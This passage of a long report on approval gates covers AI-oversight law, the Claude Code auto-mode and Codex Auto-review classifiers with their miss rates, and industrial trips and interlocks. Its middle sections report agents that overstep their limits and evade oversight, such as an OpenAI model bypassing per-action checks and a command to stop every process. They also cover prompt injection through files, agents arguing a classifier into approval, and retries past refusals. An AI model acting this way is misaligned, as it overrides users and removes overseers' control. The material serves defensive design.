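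None of these duties apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

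#### Dismissals in California

California adopted a narrower but more concrete rule on 30 September 2026, effective 1 July 2027. The act (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

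This gate fails closed, in the sense used for payment gates. If the reviewer is absent or evidence is missing, the employer can't use the output. The employer also bears the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using innocuous tools, according to HR Dive. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2026 act too, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect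 workers from AI risks* (2026). The civil penalty of $500 per violation may not deter a large employer by itself, but courts can also award damages.

The offshore rule is the only one of the three below that expressly protects the person who refuses.

| What the approver needs | US offshore stop-work rule | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Anyone can stop the work | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output | The employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds wrong |
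| Information | The worker sees the danger directly | Means to understand the system and interpret its output | The data behind the output, or other evidence |
| Time | Work stays stopped until the danger has passed | Not specified | Not specified, but the output is unusable until a human corroborates it |
| Few enough cases | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Protection from reprisal | Yes | Not specified | For employees who use the act or help enforce it, without expressly naming the reviewer |

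None of them limits how many cases one person can review. A Californian employer could ask one manager to corroborate 200 dismissals in a day, and each employee would receive a notice stating that a human had reviewed the decision.

### Repairing approval or shifting blame

Some researchers and designers attribute the low refusal rates to bad prompts and expect better ones to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a test of this idea in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organised around the cumulative consequences of the agent's actions, so comparing them separates the effect of organisation from the effect of more information. The experiment included legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones, so a screen that merely made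 people refuse more often would not look like an improvement.

People can also set rules in advance instead of approving each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants set standing rules for an AI assistant before a simulated day of 18 actions, and another group allowed or denied each action as it came up. Setting rules in advance gives people time to think without holding up an action, but the rules can cover only situations that people foresaw.

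Neither design can show whether a repair lasts, because twelve decisions, or 18 actions in about 15 minutes, are too few to reproduce the conditions in which the Claude Code testers did worst, after 50 prompts or more. A screen that works well for the first dozen payments may be as easy to ignore as the old one by the four hundredth. Asking less often is probably the more reliable repair, and it still leaves a role for people. Even Anthropic, which sells the classifier, recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

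Critics think requiring human approval is itself the problem. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty algorithms seem legitimate. A critic quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly complains that many people stop worrying about an AI system once a human reviews its decisions.

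*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that human to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. The manufacturer's log could shift blame to the clerk in this way. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the log shows the clerk's name, the time and the word "approved", but not that the clerk had 36 seconds and a screen without the account number.

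Green objects to policies that assume people can catch a machine's errors, and he proposes that agencies should have to provide evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. Supporters of better approval screens are trying to produce such evidence, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Until an organisation could show that its reviewers catch errors, Green's proposal would require it to stop using the algorithm or justify using it without relying on their review. The AI Act and the Californian act, by contrast, accept human review without requiring evidence of how often it finds errors.

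As in the Claude Code study, the manufacturer could measure how often the clerk stops fraud by occasionally adding a fake fraud to the clerk's queue and blocking it whatever the clerk decides. On the figures above, a clerk who stops fewer than about 40% of the fakes is not worth consulting and should not take the blame for the real frauds.

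## AI models as approvers of other AI agents' actions

The classifier that outperformed the testers in the Claude Code study is the approver in "auto mode". It is a language model that reads what the agent proposes to do and decides whether the action may run. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026, and later for interactive sessions on every plan.

### One command through auto mode

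Suppose a developer asks Claude, the agent, to "clean up the pull request", which is a set of proposed changes to a shared software project. Claude tidies the code and then proposes a force push, a command that replaces the published history of the changes and can erase colleagues' work. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out a fixed order of checks, in which the first one that applies decides:

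1. **Permission rules.** The developer or the company can write rules that refuse a command, always ask a person about it, or let it run. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes, but keeps narrow ones. Suppose that none of them covers this command.
2. **The exemption for edits.** Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without approval, because the developer can review the edits later in the version history. Tidying the code therefore needs no approval. A few files don't qualify, including those that hold the agent's own settings.
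3. **The classifier.** Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including the force push.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a narrow approval rule may let a command run with a destructive option that nobody anticipated, without the classifier ever receiving it. A setting sends all shell commands to the classifier instead, but this delays each one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as it worked in March 2026. In a fast first stage, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the model receives the same text with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the software can reuse most of the computation.

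The classifier applies rules written in ordinary language. It has to judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. Some rules are absolute. In auto mode, for example, the user can't authorise sending confidential data to an outside service, and would have to leave the mode or run the command personally. Other rules, such as the one against force pushes, don't apply if a listed exception covers the action or the user clearly requests it. The classifier should block a force push if the user only asked the agent to "clean up the pull request", because authorising one takes a clear request such as "force-push this branch".

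If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so this gate fails closed. Claude Code can also deny an action that other software changed after the review, which addresses the problem of a payment that changes after approval.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

Anthropic's approval classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's instruction file. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its actions, because the agent might persuade the classifier to allow a command by arguing that the user had "implicitly approved" it.

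Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's tools from the classifier's input, since a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to some address, the classifier doesn't receive the file but does receive the agent's attempt to send them, which the user never requested.

Anthropic tested two other sets of inputs for the classifier. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it perform worse on a set of overreaching actions. When it received only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

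Without this information, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a name or invented it, for example when the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a partial remedy. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the answer, so the classifier has a fact that the agent didn't write.

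When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions appear as the "user's" message, so any task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts. It also reviews the finished work, but can then only attach a warning to the report, so the final check is a monitor.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March.

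| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it is bound to reduce false blocks and can never reduce misses. The size of the trade is much less certain. A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The increase from 6.6% rests on only about five actions. (6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.)

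The 52 actions also exclude overreach that nobody noticed, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things as people, its true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on the cost of a false block. Suppose the manufacturer's payment gate had the error rates in the first two rows. Over 100,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 false blocks, saving $405,000 if each cost $50. It would also let through about ten more frauds, costing roughly $100,000. The second stage would therefore save money, but it would lose money if a false block cost less than about $13.

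In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It detected the force push but treated "clean up the PR" as permission for it, or treated approval of one action as covering a similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions, but the drawbacks of each rewrite outweighed the benefits. The documentation now says that an approval must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch of a force push, but Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for the 52 actions.

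#### An independent test of unclear permission

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on consent in what they describe as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They deliberately wrote requests that left it unclear what the user had authorised. According to Machine Heart's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the study used 128 scenarios based on four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. An AI model labelled the resulting 253 actions, and people did some checking.

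Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Some of these never reached the classifier because the agent made risky changes by editing project files, and such edits are exempt from its review. They are still misses for the user, although a test of the classifier alone would have left them out.

The 81% figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the researchers chose cases that are hard for this kind of approver, and nobody knows how often such requests occur in ordinary work. Still, requests like "clean up the old branches" are not unusual, and Anthropic gives vague requests to delete branches and cancel jobs as examples of what auto mode is designed to catch.

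Both sets of figures date from the spring, when the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since changed the default model and added many rules, so today's error rates could be quite different.

### Comparisons with human review

In the study with the swapped commands, the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic reports enough data to calculate how often the classifier and the testers agreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
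|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier let through | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had also reviewed everything the classifier let through, they would have stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, raising the combined rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. So the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch, and a second approver added less than its own refusal rate would suggest.

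The classifier's block rate also stayed the same however long the session lasted, whereas the testers' fell. But these commands were clearly dangerous and the testers had not asked for them, so the study provides little evidence about the classifier's main weakness, which is judging how much a real request authorizes.

#### Why the session comparison is weaker evidence

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

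Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the sessions may differ in other ways. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. Auto mode sessions could instead contain more harm because they run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more opportunities to cause damage.

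The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would have been found in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so manual approval would look slightly better. Auto mode could just as easily look better with the actual shares, but Anthropic doesn't report them. The study with the swapped commands is much stronger evidence, because the people and the classifier judged the same cases.

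### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". It also receives an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the refusal. After a blocked force push, the agent might publish the changes on a new branch or ask the developer for permission. A false block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt.

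Allowing another attempt also gives a dangerous action another chance to get through. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts and its errors were independent, an agent that tried three times would succeed 43% of the time. The errors are probably related, so the real figure should be lower, but the number of attempts still needs a limit. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code again prompts the user to approve each action. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

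Without the second stage, agents doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of twenty refusals too often. The false-block rate would be 8.5%, so such an agent would reach the limit after about 235 actions. With the second stage, the rate is 0.4%, and it would take about 5,000 actions.

In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when the run reached a limit, since there was no user to ask. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, so the limit no longer stops an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions. Claude Code handles some deletions differently by default. If the agent tries to delete the user's home directory, a terminal prompt gives the user two minutes to respond, and the command runs only if the user approves it.

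Refusals alone don't show that the classifier catches harmful actions, because it can also block harmless ones. Vorwerck presents refusals in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May as a sign that the classifier is "doing real work". At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

An AI model can also refer doubtful cases to a person immediately. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a colleague over Slack. He dropped it when auto mode came out. This design is closer to the hold tier for payments, but the remaining 10% of actions would still produce a lot of prompts.

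### OpenAI's Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the operating system enforces the restrictions and that network access is off by default. Codex can act without approval inside the sandbox but must request approval to do anything outside it. In Auto-review mode, a second AI agent decides on those requests instead of the user.

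Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent. The main agent's training rewards it for completing tasks, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. They illustrate the effect of this review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

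| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the AI approver | Those that match an allow rule, most reading and most edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox or a rule permits |
| What the approver receives | User messages, proposed actions and project instructions | A shortened transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and tool results |
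| Can the approver investigate? | No, but Claude Code supplies a few facts | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | The user decides | Codex stops the turn |

The main disagreement is over what the reviewer should read. A reviewer that receives tool results can check where a job's name came from, but it is also exposed to hostile text and the agent's account, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

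Published error rates can't settle this disagreement. The Codex reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial examples of overreach, but this isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which comes from real actions and a different definition of overreach. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's employees had approved, though some of its refusals may have been correct because people approve requests so readily. Ji and colleagues tested only auto mode. An outside firm has tested both products against planted instructions, but Anthropic commissioned that comparison.

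OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrow override in Codex. The user can pick a refused action from a list and approve one retry of exactly that action. The reviewer then checks the request again, taking the user's approval into account, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

### Judging a whole session

Even an accurate approver can miss harm that builds up over several actions. Suppose the manufacturer's agent receives an email with a new phone number for the packaging firm and updates its records. Later, a new account number arrives, the agent calls the phone number on file to confirm it, and the pipeline pays the next invoice. An approver could reasonably accept each step. But the phone number came from the email, so a fraudster may have answered the call and confirmed their own account.

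A fixed rule could prevent this by recording one fact, as Schneider's automaton does, and blocking changes to an account soon after a change of phone number, but somebody would have to think of the rule first. The AI approvers in Claude Code and Codex also receive some of what happened earlier, so they could detect the connection, but their task is to decide whether the next action may run. They can also lose information in a long session. If a developer tells Claude not to publish anything yet, the classifier enforces this only while the message remains in the conversation, and the software may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for any restriction that must hold.

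OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods bypassed checks on individual actions during internal use. OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a component that reviews the whole session for signs that the agent is trying to get around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether it should continue.

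This component can stop only the steps that follow, like the fraud detector that blocks a supplier after the first bad payment. It also returns the decision to a person. The user should get far fewer of these alerts than permission prompts, but each one may require reading through hours of the agent's work, so OpenAI made sessions easier to inspect. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

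The evidence for the new safeguards is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but gives no numbers. The model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay, and OpenAI had also retrained it, so the replays don't isolate the effect of the session check. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and the command did no damage because it timed out.

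## Interlocks and alarms in process and machine safety

Coding agents now have several checks between them and a harmful action, but there is little data on how often all the checks fail together. Safety engineers at chemical plants routinely estimate this for their own safeguards by multiplying the failure probabilities of the individual safeguards, which works only if the safeguards fail independently.

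### Four layers around a fuel tank

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. Industry and regulators, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), responded with new guidance. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) works out the alarm and trip settings for a tank that is 20 metres high, holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour.

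A plant typically has four layers:

- The control system runs normal operation. For the tank, it includes a level gauge, a computer, a valve and the operator who supervises the filling, and it should stop the flow at the planned level.
- An alarm tells the operator that the level is still rising, and the operator has to stop the flow.
- A trip stops the flow automatically when the level gets dangerously high.
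- Physical relief needs no signal. On a pressurised vessel, for example, the pressure itself pushes open a relief valve. A petrol tank has a weaker last layer, a surrounding wall called a bund, which holds spilt liquid but doesn't stop a vapour cloud from forming.

| What should happen | Level | Time left before overflow |
|---|---|---|
| The control system stops the filling | 19.52 m | 12 minutes |
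| The alarm sounds | 19.72 m | 7 minutes |
| The trip closes the valve | 19.92 m | 2 minutes |
| The tank overflows | 20 m | – |

(The five-minute allowance in the first row comes from a second example in the guidance.) The tank level rises 4 centimetres a minute, so the operator has five minutes to stop the flow before the trip stops it.

According to HSE's *Control systems*, a trip detects that a process has left its safe limits and brings it back to a safe state, whereas an interlock blocks commands that could take it outside those limits, such as opening the inlet of a full tank. An interlock is therefore a gate in the usual sense. A trip interrupts something already under way, but acts before the commit point, which for the tank is the overflow. An interlock releases by itself once its condition is met, while a trip normally stays in force until someone resets it.

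### Why a recorder earns no credit

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), known as IEC 61511, adapts it to the process industries. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, distinguishes requirements for what a safety function must do from requirements for how likely it must be to work. For example, the tank's trip might have to "close the inlet valve at 19.92 metres" and fail to do so no more than once in 200 demands (occasions when the trip is needed).

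A recorder can't meet the first kind of requirement. HSE counts a safeguard as a protection layer only if it can detect the hazard, determine what to do about it and act in time. Recording the level can at most detect the hazard, so there is no protective action whose reliability anyone could specify. Even a separate level sensor with its own alarm is only part of a layer until the plant adds someone to respond and a valve for them to close. A written procedure isn't a layer either, because it can't detect a hazard or act on one. The rules file in Dhuri's experiment with coding agents has the same limitation.

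Records are still essential for estimating how reliable the other layers are. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, discuss the risk studies that British fuel depots submitted after Buncefield. They list a site's own failure history as good supporting evidence, but one engineer told them he didn't know where his company's error probabilities came from, only that it had always used them.

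### From sensor to valve

A trip has three parts: a sensor that measures the level, a logic unit that compares it with the limit, and a valve that stops the flow. Each can fail, so HSE recommends designs in which a fault either becomes apparent or produces the safe state.

Many sensors send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A level sensor sends 4 milliamps when the tank is empty, so a current of zero means a wire has broken, and the logic unit can raise a fault alarm or trip. A simple on-off switch gives no such sign if it sticks in the "safe" position.

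The valve uses a principle called de-energise-to-trip. During filling, the logic unit supplies current to a small solenoid valve, which keeps compressed air in the main valve's actuator. The air holds the main valve open against a spring. When the level reaches 19.92 metres, the logic unit cuts the current, the solenoid lets the air out and the spring closes the valve. A power cut, a severed cable or a burst air line also closes the valve, so the trip fails closed under these faults.

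However, a blown fuse also stops the filling, which is a false block. The principle also doesn't help if the valve jams. HSE notes that actuators, which include valves, are often the most unreliable part of a trip.

A spring alone cannot put some processes into a safe state. A reactor that generates heat may need cooling water or a chemical that stops the reaction, and delivering either may require electricity. In that case, the backup power supply is part of the safety system and has to be as reliable as the rest of it.

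### How often a trip fails

A trip on a well-run tank may sit idle for years. If its valve jams, nobody notices until someone tests the trip or it has to act. The chance that the trip is broken when it has to act is its probability of failure on demand.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden, and T the time between tests. Assume that each test finds every fault and that repairs are quick. At time t after a test, the probability that the trip has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, so the average is

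PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

If a safety device has 0.01 hidden failures a year and is tested annually, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, or one in 200 demands. Testing every five years raises the average to 0.025, or one in 40, and the probability reaches nearly 0.05 by the end of the fifth year.

The standards sort these averages into safety integrity levels (SILs), which Iddir, a risk-quantification engineer, describes as order-of-magnitude bands.

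| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | The example trip |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Tested every five years (0.025) |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Tested every year (0.005) |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | |

The same equipment can therefore drop a level if the plant tests it less often, and a supplier's claim that a valve is "SIL 2" means little without a test interval. Besides limiting the average, the standards set requirements for fault tolerance and for how the plant designs, maintains and modifies the system.

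For a complete trip, engineers add the failure probabilities of the sensor, logic unit and valve. Suppose the sensor accounts for 0.004 of the 0.01 failures a year, the logic unit for 0.001 and the valve for 0.005. With annual tests, their failure probabilities are 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.005.

A test that covers only some of the faults soon reaches a limit. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* considers a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year in a plant that shuts down for full tests every four years, which gives 0.032. Moving the valve slightly every three months, without closing it, reveals the faults behind 0.009 of the 0.016 and reduces the figure to 0.015. But even if the plant did this every hour, the figure could never fall below 0.014, because the other faults would still wait up to four years. (The failure rates are illustrative.)

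### Multiplying the layers

A layer-of-protection analysis multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each layer fails. Suppose that filling continues past the planned level once every ten years, the operator fails to respond properly to one alarm in ten, and the trip fails once in 200 demands.

| Safeguards | Overflows per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the control system | 0.1 | 10 years |
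| Alarm | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 100 years |
| Alarm, and trip tested every five years | 0.01 × 0.025 = 0.00025 | 4,000 years |
| Alarm, and trip tested every year | 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 | 20,000 years |

The trip makes an overflow 200 times rarer. At one overflow in 20,000 years per tank, a depot with 20 such tanks would have one about every 1,000 years. Regulators consider the total risk. The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance for inspectors of British sites with major accident hazards, adds up the risks from every independent event that could harm the same river or habitat before comparing the total with a limit.

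The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. Chambers and Pearson report that a depot may not assume fewer than 0.0876 dangerous failures a year for an ordinary control system, about one in eleven years, so 0.1 is near the most favourable value allowed. Human errors can be much more frequent. In an HSE example, someone who gets a weekly task wrong 1% of the time makes 0.52 errors a year. With that starting figure, the fully protected tank would overflow about once in 3,800 years. A tank can overflow for several reasons, such as a stuck gauge or a delivery sent to the wrong tank. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes applying the analysis to each cause.

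### The limit on credit for operators

Under the HSE guidance of 2009, the estimated 0.1 probability of failure is also the lowest a plant can claim for an ordinary alarm, even if the sensor and horn are far more reliable. To claim a lower one, the plant has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety function and have specialists assess them to SIL 1. The guidance rules out SIL 2 for any function that includes an operator's response. HSE's older page is slightly less strict. It gives 0.1 as typical and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care, and mentions alarm systems designed to SIL 2.

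The limit is low because the operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it before the tank overflows. Operators at well-run plants may never have met the situation before, which makes this harder. Chambers and Pearson add that a person's reliability can vary from hour to hour with tiredness, illness and stress. Some depots had nevertheless claimed that their operators made only one error in 1,000 attempts. HSE's human-factors experts considered this rate very low and in need of strong evidence.

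A company shouldn't apply the 0.1 figure to people who approve an AI agent's actions. Testers in the Claude Code study missed 86% of dangerous commands, not the 10% that figure implies. HSE expects a plant to have a written and well-practised response to the alarm, someone always available to carry it out, and a clear indication of the hazard. An approver who sees hundreds of similar prompts has a different task, because most of the prompts need no response and nothing marks the one that does.

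### What a shared sensor does

Multiplying the two failure probabilities is correct only if the trip's chance of failing stays the same when the alarm has failed. That isn't true if both use the same sensor. With the figures above, the sensor is broken 0.2% of the time, and neither the alarm nor the trip works when it is. The probability that both fail rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0023, and the tank overflows about once in 4,400 years instead of once in 20,000.

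The problem is much worse if the control system uses that sensor too. If the gauge sticks at 15 metres, the control system keeps filling the tank, the alarm stays silent and the trip never acts, so the stuck gauge is both the starting event and the failure of both layers. Even if it caused only one in ten of the starting events, the tank would overflow about once in 100 years, so the trip would add almost no protection. The COMAH Competent Authority allows credit for only one layer when an alarm and a trip share a sensor, and HSE allows none for an alarm that relies on the gauge whose failure started the problem.

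Independent layers need separate sensors and valves, and they cannot share a power supply whose failure could disable both layers. The people involved also need to be independent. The simplest rule in the HSE guidance is to assume that an operator who forgot to stop the filling will also miss the alarm. HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), points out that operators both run the process and reduce its risks, which makes their independence hard to demonstrate.

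Adding a second person may not help much. Chambers and Pearson describe a study in which one operator read the tank's level and another checked it by dipping the tank. The depot gave each an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied them to get one in a million, although the two worked together and could influence each other. HSE suggests asking why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed. If the first person tells the checker which valve to inspect, the checker may inspect the wrong valve and confirm that it is closed. The testers and the classifier in the Claude Code study also missed some of the same things.

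Engineers account for overlap between duplicate devices with a separate term. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists formulas for several arrangements, including two channels of which either can trip the plant. If all faults stay hidden until the test and repairs take no time, the formula reduces to

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2,

where β is the share of failures that disable both channels. With 0.01 failures a year, annual tests and no shared failures, a second channel cuts the probability from 0.005 to about 0.00003, a factor of 150. If 10% of failures are shared, the result is about 0.0005, and the second channel helps by a factor of only nine or ten. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared failures, so a third identical channel would hardly reduce it.

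### Guards and padlocks on machines

Factories use interlocks to keep people away from moving parts. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, covers how to choose these devices and make them hard to defeat. In a typical design, a press can't run while its guard is open, and opening the guard during a cycle stops it. Closing the guard allows the press to run again, but the operator has to start it with a separate command.

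The switch often works in "positive mode", meaning the moving guard forces the electrical contacts apart. If a spring separated them instead, a broken spring or welded contacts could leave the machine running with the guard open.

A machine may take too long to stop after someone opens its guard. A hand moving at 1.6 metres a second travels 80 centimetres in half a second, so if a blade needs half a second to stop, the guard has to be at least 80 centimetres from it. For machines that take longer, designers lock the guard until the movement has stopped. Choosing between these designs resembles choosing between running a check while an AI agent works and making the agent wait for the result.

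A guard interlock doesn't protect a maintenance worker inside a machine if a colleague closes the guard and presses start. For this work, factories use lockout. The worker shuts off the machine's energy supply at an isolating switch or valve, locks that switch or valve in the off position with a personal padlock, and keeps the key. The worker then releases any stored energy, such as compressed air, and checks that the machine can't start. If five people work on the machine, each adds a lock, and the machine stays off until all five have removed their locks.

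The US lockout rule doesn't accept a push-button or selector switch as the isolating device, because these only send a signal to the control system, which may be faulty. The rule normally allows only the worker who attached a lock to remove it. If that worker has gone home, the employer may remove it under a set procedure, which includes confirming that the worker is absent and making sure they know the lock has been removed before they return to work.

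Lockout gives the worker an unusually strong right to refuse. The person who would be injured decides when the machine may run, doesn't have to justify the delay, and keeps that authority even if a deadline passes. The clerk who approves supplier payments has none of these advantages. But lockout protects only workers who attach the lock, so it depends on training and supervision.

### What carries over to software

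De-energise-to-trip has a close equivalent in software. A tool that needs Fatmi's signed token stays idle if the gate crashes, much as the valve stays shut in a power cut. If the gate had to send a "stop" message instead, it could not block the tool after a crash.

A company can also apply lockout to an agent that makes payments. An accountant correcting the supplier list could suspend the agent's access to the bank and hold the only permission to restore it. A written instruction not to pay anyone would be more like a warning sign on a machine, because the agent would still be able to pay.

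Software checks can lose their independence just as easily. If the fraud detector and the clerk both compare an invoice with the supplier list, a fraudster who has altered the list can deceive both. Two approvers that use the same AI model may also share weaknesses, even on separate servers. Calling the supplier on a number from an old paper contract is more like adding a second sensor, because the check doesn't rely on the supplier list.

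The formula λT/2 applies to software gates only for failures that nobody notices. If a gate silently stopped checking payments twice a year, a daily test would limit the time without protection to about 0.3% on average, compared with about 8% for a monthly test. A software gate can be tested far more often than a plant trip because a test payment takes little effort, whereas a full trip test may require shutting down the plant.

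The formula applies to functions that are needed no more than about once a year. If a payment gate that receives 100 fraudulent payments a year broke down, the next one would arrive within four days on average, and the gate would let every one through until someone repaired it.

A wrong rule has no comparable failure rate. If an engineer sets the trip on the 20-metre tank to 20.2 metres, the trip will fail on every demand, however reliable the valve is. HSE treats such errors as systematic failures and relies on careful specification, design and control of changes to prevent them. Duplicating the equipment doesn't help, because two servers with the same 30-day rule will both pay a fraudster who has waited 31 days. A second check with a different design might catch that payment.

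A company can still measure what share of frauds a rule or an AI model misses, but that share depends on which frauds people attempt. Unlike a valve failure, fraud is deliberate. A fraudster who learns that older accounts pass will use only those, so a rule that missed 10% of last year's frauds could miss all of this year's.

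## The same hazard with a warning and with a block

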